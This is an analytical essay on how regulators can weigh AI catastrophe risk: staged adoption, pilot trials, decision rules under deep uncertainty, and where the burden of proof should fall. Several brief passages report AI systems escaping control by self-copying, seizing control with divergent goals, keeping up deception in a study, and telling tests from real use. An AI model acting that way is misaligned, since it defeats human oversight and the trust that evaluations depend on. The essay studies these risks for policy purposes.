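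The second result is fragile. It holds only when the damage is large. If a stuck sector's output exceeds the damage, the sector still produces a net gain in the long run, and faster growth then speeds up adoption. The result also depends on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. If the discount rate is 6% instead of 4%, the same formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 32 for the slower one, which reverses the ranking. The model doesn't work when growth exceeds the discount rate, so it cannot be applied to the 10% growth that Jones considered. The case for a gradual start is more robust, since it requires only a risk of getting stuck and evidence that arrives with time.

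Unregulated companies would adopt the technology faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A tax on each sector's use of the technology could correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about each sector. A simpler policy is to keep the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until p has fallen far enough.

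### Learning only from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and doubts that it fits AI. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave in much the same way outside the laboratory. But a social media algorithm can seem harmless at first, then change how people behave once millions use it. If harms appear only through use, restricting the technology also slows learning about them.

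Gans's model has two periods. In each period, using the technology everywhere yields a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, does damage d. Suppose b is 1, d is 10 and both periods count equally. Without learning, the technology is worth using only if the probability of harm is below b/d, or 10%. Now suppose a period of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it. A safe technology yields 2 over both periods, and a harmful one loses 9 before the regulator withdraws it. The break-even probability rises to 2/11, or 18%, so a regulator may want to try a technology that would not be worth using without learning.

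In Gans's notation, the limit is (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), where δ is the weight on the second period. The January 2024 draft gives the denominator as d − δb, but the sum in its own proof leads to d + δb. The draft's formula would put the limit at 22% here, so at a probability of 20%, a technology would be adopted despite an average loss of 0.2. The slip does not affect the main argument, and the published version, Gans (2025), still concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption.

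That conclusion is weaker when adoption is irreversible. The next table shows how the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with no learning. An optimist here is a regulator who would adopt the technology even without learning, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
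| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Partial adoption can be the best choice in the irreversible case. With the same numbers and a 10% probability of harm, adopting the technology everywhere and never adopting it are both worth zero on average. Now suppose half of the economy adopts it first and, if the technology is harmful, there is a 50% chance that this reveals the harm. If harm is revealed, the regulator cannot reverse the first half's adoption but can stop the other half from adopting. Otherwise, the probability of harm falls to about 5%, and the other half can adopt too. This plan is worth 0.225 on average.

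Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and distinguishes these from catastrophic risks. The argument is persuasive for these non-catastrophic harms, provided that the technology can still be withdrawn. But withdrawing a technology becomes harder as it spreads. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of light-water reactors. The American navy chose them for its submarines, and private companies then built on this design for power stations, although an alternative was probably safer. By the time people worried about safety, the other designs were far less developed. A regulator who speeds up adoption to learn about a technology may therefore lose the ability to act on what they learn.

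### Small trials

A small trial can produce evidence from real use while most people are still unexposed. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends such trials over a pause while it is still possible to limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention experiments in a few sectors but leave them to future research.

In the two-period example, suppose the regulator learns nothing by waiting but can find out whether the technology is harmful by deploying it at 1% of full scale. If the harm shrinks in proportion, a harmful technology causes a loss of 0.2 in the trial instead of 20. Running the trial, then deploying fully if it goes well, has an expected value of about 0.937. That is well above the 0.68 from deploying everywhere at once, and almost as high as the value of finding out without any exposure.

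Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out how large such a trial should be. In their model, a regulator approves a low-risk algorithm at once and requires a test on a limited number of users for a riskier one. After the test, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. The first few users provide so much information that some testing is always worthwhile for an algorithm too risky to release at once. With one possible setting of the model, for example, a test on 1% of the users needed to guarantee an informative result has a 10% chance of producing one, and a test on 25% of them has a 50% chance.

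Developers in the model would also run tests voluntarily, but on too many people, because they ignore most of the harm to others and are more optimistic than the regulator. Making them pay for the damage does not solve this, since optimists expect to pay little. Guerreiro and colleagues describe Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real case of voluntary testing. They also point to financial regulation, where more than 50 authorities have adopted limited trials of new products since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015. They cite Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), who find that adjusting a cap on users as evidence comes in is a good policy even when the regulator does not know how companies learn.

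*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026) models a similar choice for a company buying AI, which can install a system throughout its business, run a pilot or wait. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Faster progress in AI can be a reason to postpone full installation, because a company that commits early may be left with a system that benefits little from later improvements. This resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's result, but the reason for delay is that the system may become obsolete, not that it may be dangerous, and the model covers only the company's own costs.

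### When the first failure ends the trial

All of these trials depend on a small test causing only a small failure, but the harm from some dangers does not shrink with the size of the test. A single escaped virus can start a pandemic, and an AI system that could copy itself beyond anyone's control would need to escape only once. Suppose a harmful technology in the two-period example causes the full loss of 20 even at 1% of full scale. The trial is then worth −0.25 on average, which is worse than either deploying everywhere or never deploying. It carries the whole risk of full deployment and brings almost none of the benefit in the first period.

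Guerreiro and colleagues briefly consider an irreversible release. The best policy in that case is to approve an algorithm if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, and to forbid it otherwise. They get this result by giving the second period no weight, so learning has no value. This is a crude way to model a release that half the economy could still avoid, but a fair way to model a failure that leaves nobody to use what was learned. Tewari's pilots are no guide here, because a company can lose at most the price of the pilot.

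Gans's argument for speed is also no longer convincing. It depends on the regulator being able to withdraw a harmful technology after one bad period, which limits the loss to 9 in the example. If the loss from the first failure were a million times the yearly benefit, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 18% to about 2 in a million.

Delay does better in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, partly because their disasters are survivable. If every sector that had switched were stuck after a disaster, instead of half of them, full adoption of the slower-growing technology would come only about ten years later. The damage would still be confined to the sectors that had switched. Their belief update also depends on evidence that arrives without adoption. If only widespread use could trigger the disaster, 20 disaster-free years without widespread use would provide no evidence about the risk, and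 p would still be 20%.

The case for waiting is therefore strongest when people can learn about a fatal failure without causing one, for instance from theory, weaker systems or truly isolated experiments. Researchers disagree about how much can be learned about AI this way. If nothing can be learned, the bottom row of the first table applies, so waiting has no option value and the regulator's decision depends on whether p exceeds the break-even probability.

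## How to choose when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

The break-even rule cannot guide a choice when nobody can say whether p, the probability of catastrophe, is above or below B/(B + L). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) describes a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Both of Jones's cutoffs for a society with γ = 2 (4.9% for growth alone and 29% with halved mortality) fall inside that range.

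Forecasters disagree just as much. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the risk from AI at 0.1% and worried participants put it at 25%. If both groups applied the same formula with a cutoff anywhere between those figures, they would give opposite advice.

In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A roulette wheel is a case of risk. Keynes's examples of uncertainty included the price of copper in twenty years. Deep uncertainty, in this sense, means that nobody can give an outcome a well-founded probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, adds a middle category, bounded uncertainty, in which people know the range of the probability but not where in that range it lies. The break-even rule still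 works if the whole range is on one side of the cutoff. If p is between 1% and 5%, a regulator should hold back when the cutoff is 0.1% and go ahead when it is 20%. The rule fails only when the cutoff is inside the range, for example at 3%.

One old suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Sunstein calls this arbitrary. The resulting probability also depends on how someone lists the possibilities. If a technology can only be safe or catastrophic, the probability of catastrophe is 50%, but adding "a minor accident" cuts it to 33%.

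### Whether the estimates can guide policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can justify an estimate by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have seen thousands of small impacts and have a physical model that relates size to frequency. Nobody has such a model for AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the extinction risk from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%.

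A good track record does not show whose estimate of a rare catastrophe to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same estimates but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

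Agreement can be misleading too. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. But Kauk thinks the models are probably averaging what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Saeri and colleagues likewise describe their own panel's figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

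Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader's comment below the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a sensible policy should also do some good if the risk is high. The reader is right, because Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is a good reason to distrust any particular value of p but does not favour going ahead over holding back. Their case for going ahead depends on a separate premise, that anyone who wants to restrict freedom must justify the estimate behind the restriction. Price, by contrast, places the heavier burden on those who dismiss the danger.

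### Choosing the least bad worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it can be applied without knowing any probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defended the rule in 2006, gives the example of two options. The first ends with either $100 or being shot, and the second with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds would do well to choose the second.

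Maximin is a poor rule for everyday choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth either 7 or 6 with one worth either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is better, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet conditions adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and finds the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

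For AI, the hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the gains they would give up. A permanent ban on something that might halve mortality fails it, because most people care about decades of extra life. A delay of a few months comes closer to meeting it, at least for people who doubt that AI is about to cure ageing. Sunstein raises the same objection to Gardiner's main example, climate change, where drastic cuts in emissions would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty. If the condition holds only when precautions require people to give up very little, the rule is close to trivial.

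In 1975, the economist John Harsanyi criticized maximin with the example of someone in New York who is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, which might crash, so under maximin the person should stay in New York. Gardiner's conditions rule out using maximin here, since the traveller knows that crashes are rare and cares a lot about the better job. Economists have also objected more generally that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this assumes the chooser has probabilities, and under pure uncertainty there are none. But he concedes that the objection has force under bounded uncertainty. If people know that a risk lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule would still require them to pay almost anything to remove it. Sunstein also thinks that pure uncertainty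 is rare in regulation, so the objection applies to most real cases.

Sunstein's earlier article, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), proposed precautions against the worst case whenever catastrophe is possible, partly because people tend to underrate truly catastrophic losses and politicians put off precautions that impose costs now and bring benefits much later. The 2024 article is more tentative. It suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would ban it, but a country that can easily bear that loss should not. These questions need only rough magnitudes, which a regulator may have even without any probabilities. They are least helpful when the worst case is far worse than the other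 bad outcomes and avoiding it would also mean losing a great deal, as may be true of AI.

Other rules that don't use probabilities can lead to the opposite decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dying lake that iron acetate might save. Scientists disagree about whether the lake needs the treatment, would die despite it or would recover without it, and the treatment would certainly harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result of treatment is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret instead compares each result with the best one possible in the same circumstances. Treating the lake can turn out at most 5 worse than that best result, and doing nothing can turn out 7 worse, so this rule favours treatment. *There is no core to precaution* concludes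 that no single rule, including Gardiner's, captures what people mean by precaution.

### Repeated chances of ruin

In 2014 Nassim Taleb and four co-authors proposed keeping the precautionary principle for ruin, by which they meant irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. People can average out ordinary losses over many attempts, as insurers do, but ruin ends the series. If each attempt carries a probability p of ruin, the chance that it happens at least once in n attempts is

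1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a gambler makes a series of bets, each with a 99% chance of increasing their wealth by 10% and a 1% chance of wiping it out. Each bet raises wealth by 8.9% on average, so it is worth taking by the usual test of expected value. But after 100 bets, 63% of such gamblers have nothing left. After 500 bets, more than 99% have nothing, and the average is high only because the few who remain have enormous fortunes.

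This argument does not require an estimate of p, because ruin becomes practically certain in the end as long as p stays above some fixed level, however low. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, Taleb and co-authors add that a lack of observed harm does not rule out hidden risk, because models of complex systems include only what scientists have been able to find.

Critics reply that this proves too much, since everything carries some chance of ruin. Häggström notes that even crossing a street could set off events that end in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. Ruin may also be very far off. At one chance in a billion per year, it becomes more likely than not only after about 690 million years. If p falls quickly enough, ruin may never become likely. For example, a risk of 1% this decade that halves every decade afterwards adds up to less than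 2% over all time.

Restraint also carries a risk of ruin, from asteroids, wars and pandemics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI because, as Häggström reports, he hopes AI will save people from such dangers. Taleb and co-authors apply their argument only to harm that can spread worldwide. They include genetically modified crops, a fear that Sunstein says now looks badly out of date. Their reasoning shows that a society cannot keep taking the same risk of ruin forever, but not that any single risk is too large.

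### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, published in 2009, was about climate change. It concerns how much people should give up today to have slightly more in a future that may be disastrous. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. The dollar's expected value is the sum of its value in each possible future multiplied by the probability of that future. This sum is finite if each further halving is less than a quarter as likely as the one before, but infinite if the probabilities fall more slowly.

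In symbols, let consumption fall from 1 to e^(−x), and let f(x) be the probability density of a loss of size x. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then proportional to

∫ e^(γx) f(x) dx

A distribution has a thin tail if extreme outcomes become unlikely very quickly, as with people's heights. For a bell curve, f(x) shrinks faster than e^(γx) grows, so the integral is finite. A distribution has a fat tail if extremes become unlikely slowly, with f(x) shrinking like a power of x. In that case e^(γx) grows faster than f(x) shrinks, so the integral is infinite. Weitzman showed that ignorance can produce a fat tail. With only a few observations, scientists don't know how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for that doubt makes extreme outcomes more probable. Taken literally, his theorem implies that people should give up almost everything they have now to make the worst futures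 slightly less poor.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinity comes from assuming that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing. People accept small risks of death for modest rewards, which they would not do if this were true. The same assumption would justify spending nearly everything to avert a tiny chance of an asteroid strike. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, the total is finite again. Weitzman recognised this, but answered that the result then depends heavily on where economists set the limit, and they have little evidence for choosing it.

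Nordhaus's reply works well for extinction. If the loss is the death of everyone alive, L is huge but finite, so the break-even rule applies again and still requires a value for p. Weitzman's argument still shows that a lack of data about extreme outcomes is no reason to treat them as negligible, which is a common mistake.

### Proportionate and consistent precautions

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel treats the weak form of the precautionary principle, that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, as a limit on which decision rules people may use. Steel's book offers no formula to replace p, but it requires proportionality, meaning that a precaution should be stronger when the threat is more plausible and more severe. Proportionality includes consistency, so the version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also count against it. If several precautions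 pass, people should prefer the least damaging one.

Suppose a government restricts any activity that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and therefore bans advanced AI. If the ban could plausibly leave people defenceless against a pandemic that AI would have stopped, the same rule forbids the ban. To avoid this contradiction, the government can require stronger evidence of danger, so that only one of the two threats qualifies, or choose a milder measure, such as a short delay, that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. This is Steel's reply to the objection, associated with Sunstein, that precaution forbids everything.

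The weakness is that someone has to set the level of evidence, and an advocate could choose one that only the danger of the opposing option meets. Matching a precaution to both plausibility and severity also looks like multiplying p by L with very rough numbers. This is still easier than the break-even calculation, because people can often tell which of two threats has better evidence even when they can't put a probability on either. When experts disagree even about that, as they do about building or banning advanced AI, consistency rules out bad arguments on both sides but does not determine which option is better.

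### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A rule that gives weight to unlikely catastrophes may also give weight to absurd ones. In a 2009 story by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But whatever tiny probability he gives it, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. The same reasoning applies if the mugger threatens enormous harm instead.

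Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2024 that this problem is very hard to avoid. In their example, a person who is sure of one more year of life can trade it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for ten times as many years at 99.9% of that chance, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in a billion trillion of an unimaginably long life, and will otherwise die at once. Accepting every trade is reckless, while stopping at some point is timid because it means giving up a vastly larger gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining option is to hold that each trade is an improvement but the last position is worse than the first, which means denying that a series of improvements must leave the person better off. Critics of precaution face the same choice, so it is not a special objection to precaution.

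How much Pascal's mugging matters for AI depends on the probability of catastrophe and the number of lives at stake. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström gives that figure serious weight but, because of these puzzles, does not treat it as enough to forbid the risk. Including Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people raises the average to ten billion deaths, more than the number now alive. Arguments that count future people in this way are the most vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. An estimate of 0.38% is not vulnerable to it, since people buy insurance against less likely events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a real 1% risk would justify drastic measures but object that nobody has shown the risk to be that high.

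### Whether precaution conflicts with rational choice

The philosopher Martin Peterson claimed in 2006 to have proved that no serious version of the precautionary principle can be a rational decision rule. In his simplest version of the principle, if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, people should prefer the one less likely to do so. No ranking of options can satisfy this rule together with three conditions on rational choice: people can rank all their options in a consistent order, they never prefer an option that turns out worse whatever happens, and a large enough chance of something better can outweigh a small enough chance of a fatal outcome.

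Two medicines illustrate the conflict. One cures a disease and kills two patients in a billion, while the other does nothing and kills one in a billion. This form of precaution chooses the useless medicine, but the last of Peterson's conditions requires choosing the cure once the risk is small enough.

Defenders of precaution have questioned both the setting and the conditions of Peterson's result. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall objects that Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes, a full ranking of them and knowledge of which are more likely, whereas the precautionary principle is meant for cases without these. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent? (2017)* also disputes the condition about outweighing, because some losses may not be comparable with any gain. But Stewart (2025), in *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*, extends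 Peterson's result to deep uncertainty and to values that people cannot compare, so those replies alone are not enough. A better reply is that few defenders want a rule under which the slightest difference in risk overrides any benefit. Gardiner's version does not apply when the gains matter, and Steel's requires proportionality. Peterson's result is a good reason not to give precaution absolute priority, but a much weaker objection to these limited versions.

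### When a danger is plausible enough to count

All of these approaches need some way to exclude the mugger. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars who disagree about nearly everything else in this debate accept that precaution requires a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched one. But they draw the line in different places. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* quotes a version of the principle that requires a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the activity could cause a catastrophe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik asks for scientific arguments, such as a close precedent or a good fit with what is already known. He thinks a threat can be plausible even if it will almost certainly never happen.

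Numerical limits are stricter in form but vary widely. Price's crude ceiling for AI is one in ten million, while Aaronson's is 2%, which is 200,000 times higher. Applying such a limit also requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which is unknown here.

Lohn proposes two measures that separate evidence from ignorance. Imagine a die with three visible faces, one marked with a star and two blank. Belief is the share of the probability that the evidence supports, here 1/6, since only one face certainly has a star. Plausibility is the share that the evidence does not rule out, here 4/6, since all three hidden faces might also have stars. Someone forced to give a single probability might say 1/3, based on the visible faces. Similarly, an expert who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% may know a great deal or almost nothing. Lohn calculates that 25% is compatible with a belief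 of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%.

Regulators would rarely hold anything back if they waited for high belief, but would hold back nearly everything new if they acted on high plausibility. The measures also depend on how analysts interpret experts' answers. Lohn combines two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If analysts treat the rest of each expert's confidence as ignorance, the combined belief is 32%. If they treat it as confidence in safety, one standard method gives 3%. Lohn therefore suggests that policymakers ask experts separately about the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe.

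An AI catastrophe has a more plausible mechanism than the mugger's threat. Häggström argues that machines could, perhaps fairly soon, far exceed humans in the abilities needed to take control of the world, and that their goals may differ from people's unless developers prevent it. Researchers can test parts of this argument. Lohn mentions a study in which models kept up a deception 85% of the time, but notes that experts still do not know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the tournament forecasters' stories of AI takeover no more credible than anyone else's speculation.

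The more a precaution would sacrifice, the more plausible the risk should have to be. A short delay is probably justified if researchers can state and partly test a mechanism for the catastrophe. Stopping AI altogether requires a more plausible risk than that, because AI might save lives, and that possibility also rests on a plausible mechanism.

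## How "prove danger first" and "prove safety first" treat the same evidence

A judge who finds the evidence insufficient or contradictory still has to decide the case. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes the burden of proof as the rule for this situation. Regulators need such a rule too, because people either can or can't use a technology while researchers argue about its dangers.

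Suppose companies propose 1,000 new technologies, of which 990 are safe and 10 are dangerous. Researchers study them all and prove that 297 are safe and 3 are dangerous. They reach no conclusion about the other 700, of which 693 are safe and 7 are dangerous. Under either test, the 297 go on sale and the 3 do not. Under the prove-danger-first test, the 700 undecided ones also go on sale, and 7 of them cause catastrophes. Under the prove-safety-first test, the regulator blocks all 700, which prevents the 7 catastrophes but deprives people of 693 safe technologies.

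Among the undecided technologies, the prove-safety-first test holds back 99 safe ones for each dangerous one it stops. If every safe technology brings the same benefit, this test is better only if one catastrophe outweighs 99 of those benefits. This matches the break-even rule, since 7 of the 700 undecided technologies, or 1%, are dangerous.

The number held back depends on how common dangerous technologies are and how good the research is. Let q be the share of technologies that are dangerous, c the share of safe ones that researchers clear, and d the share of dangerous ones that they condemn. For each danger stopped, the regulator holds back

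[(1 − q)(1 − c)] / [q(1 − d)]

safe technologies.

| Dangerous per 1,000 | Safe ones cleared | Dangerous ones condemned | Left undecided | Safe ones held back per danger stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 30% | 693 safe, 7 dangerous | 99 |
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 630 safe, 70 dangerous | 9 |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 699.3 safe, 0.7 dangerous (on average) | 999 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 99 safe, 1 dangerous | 99 |
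| 10 | 90% | 30% | 99 safe, 7 dangerous | 14 |
| 10 | 30% | 90% | 693 safe, 1 dangerous | 693 |

If researchers get equally better at clearing safe technologies and condemning dangerous ones, fewer technologies are left undecided, so the choice of test matters less, but the ratio stays at 99. The ratio changes if they are better at one than the other. When safe technologies are easier to clear, an undecided one is suspicious. If researchers are instead better at catching dangerous technologies, an undecided one is probably safe, and blocking it is harder to justify. A dangerous technology that researchers mistakenly clear goes on sale under either test.

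The example also assumes that society survives each catastrophe. If the first one ended society instead, and companies released their technologies in random order, the prove-danger-first test would deliver an average of only about 124 safe technologies before the end, compared with 297 under the prove-safety-first test. The prove-safety-first test would then deliver more technology, even before counting the lives lost. But this depends on how common dangerous technologies are. With one in 1,000 instead of ten, the prove-danger-first test would deliver about 650 safe technologies on average, and the prove-safety-first test about 300.

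### What else the burden decides

So far both tests have used the same evidence, but the burden of proof also affects how much evidence there is. A company that can sell its product without a study has little reason to fund one, so the public has to pay for it. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends the prove-safety-first test largely because it makes companies research the risks they create. If companies' studies raised the share of safe technologies cleared from 30% to 90%, the regulator would hold back 14 safe technologies for each dangerous one it stopped, instead of 99. But companies would have reason to fund only studies that might clear their products, so someone independent would have to check the results.

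Companies tend to know the most about their own products. In a 1995 case about French nuclear tests, Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice argued for reversing the burden of proof when damage may be irreversible, because the party causing the threat may hold most of the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this argument to AI developers. American patent law has a similar rule for manufacturing processes. According to *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), once the patent owner makes an initial showing, the accused manufacturer must prove that it used a different process.

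The comparison with patents is imperfect because a manufacturer knows which process it used, while an AI developer may not know what its model can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that researchers still understand little about how models work inside. Developers who had to prove safety would therefore need to do new research as well as disclose their records. They are still better placed to do that research than outsiders who lack access to the model.

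Under a prove-danger-first test, a company can even profit from not knowing what harm it causes. In *Commons Ignorance* (2004), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner imagines a shared pasture whose managers do not know how many cows graze there or how much damage they do. The cattle owners know more than anyone, but they withhold what they know and insist that the cows are fertilising the land. Wagner argues that American environmental law encourages this behaviour by excusing most companies from studying the harm they cause and imposing fines or new restrictions on many that report it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice to companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help an opposing lawyer in court.

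The burden of proof also determines who gains from delay. Under a prove-danger-first test, a company can keep selling while the evidence is in doubt, so it benefits from prolonging the doubt. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped the company deny the dangers of smoking. Casper and colleagues quote his later verdict that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Under a prove-safety-first test, delay benefits competitors whose products are already on sale. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, warns that precaution can justify protectionism and stifle innovation.

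How much evidence people demand can depend on what they stand to gain or lose. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) gives the example of fossil fuel companies, which profit from starting early, and people who fear for their water, who would prefer to wait for more certainty.

Without research, the burden of proof alone decides whether a technology is sold. If nobody studied any of the 1,000 technologies, the prove-danger-first test would allow all 10 dangerous ones to be sold, and the prove-safety-first test would keep all 990 safe ones off the market. Either situation can last a long time, because few people look for harm from a product that seems to work, and few companies would pay to prove a technology safe when their competitors could then sell it too.

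### Rules between the two tests

Sachs defines strong precaution as a rebuttable presumption in favour of restricting activities that pose serious threats. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the law accepts until someone produces enough evidence against it.

A presumption can shift the burden of production (the duty to present evidence), the burden of persuasion (the duty to convince whoever decides), or both. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* explains that an ordinary presumption in American federal courts shifts only the burden of production, whereas the patent rule shifts both. A law on AI could use the same steps. Critics would first have to show that a type of system could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A developer would then have to produce evidence about its own system, and legislators could decide whether it must also persuade the regulator. This would spare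 developers from answering every imaginable fear, without requiring critics to prove a danger inside a model they cannot examine.

Sachs also notes that a company could meet its burden by showing that its product's benefits outweigh the risks. In the example, it could win approval for an undecided technology with a 1% chance of being dangerous, provided that the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 99 times the benefit. This partly answers Sunstein's charge in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong precaution forbids everything, because a regulator who weighs benefits this way counts the risks of inaction. Sachs concedes, however, that strong precaution should not govern every risk.

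The standard of proof can also rise with the stakes. Suppose a regulator using the prove-safety-first test accepts weaker evidence of safety. The regulator then clears 792 safe technologies instead of 297, but also clears 2 dangerous ones by mistake. The table shows when each rule gives the best result.

| Rule | Safe ones released | Dangerous ones released | Best if one catastrophe outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
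| Prove danger first | 990 | 7 | fewer than 40 benefits |
| Prove safety first, weaker evidence accepted | 792 | 2 | 40 to 247 benefits |
| Prove safety first, strong evidence required | 297 | 0 | 248 benefits or more |

The prove-danger-first test works best when the possible losses are small, and the strictest rule works best when they are very large. But a regulator can demand too much proof of safety even when the possible losses are large. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, which Sunstein quotes in *The Paralyzing Principle*, tells people not to proceed with an activity when they do not fully understand its possible adverse effects. Researchers fully understand very few new technologies, so a regulator who took this literally would approve almost none of them.

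Another option is to release a technology with safeguards when tests cannot rule out danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies did this in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as one such model. A company can ignore an inconclusive result under a prove-danger-first test, but under this approach it must add safeguards or do better research.

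Suppose safeguards on the 700 undecided technologies lose a tenth of the benefit and prevent half of the catastrophes. They are then better than unrestricted release if one catastrophe outweighs at least 20 benefits, and better than a ban if it outweighs at most 178. If they prevent nine tenths of the catastrophes, the range widens to between 11 and 891. Both ranges assume we know how well the safeguards work. The trigger also fails if a dangerous model passes its tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

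### The dispute over evidence for AI policy

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work or even do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The 2025 edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, adds that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. The 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025, reports that the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete had grown from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour within a year. A study that takes a year may therefore describe obsolete systems.

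Restricting AI too early can be easier to correct than waiting too long. Legislators can repeal a bad rule, although this becomes difficult once companies and agencies have built their work around it. Nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Governments therefore have more reason to act early on irreversible releases than on uses they can stop later. They can also require companies to produce evidence, instead of restricting AI or waiting.

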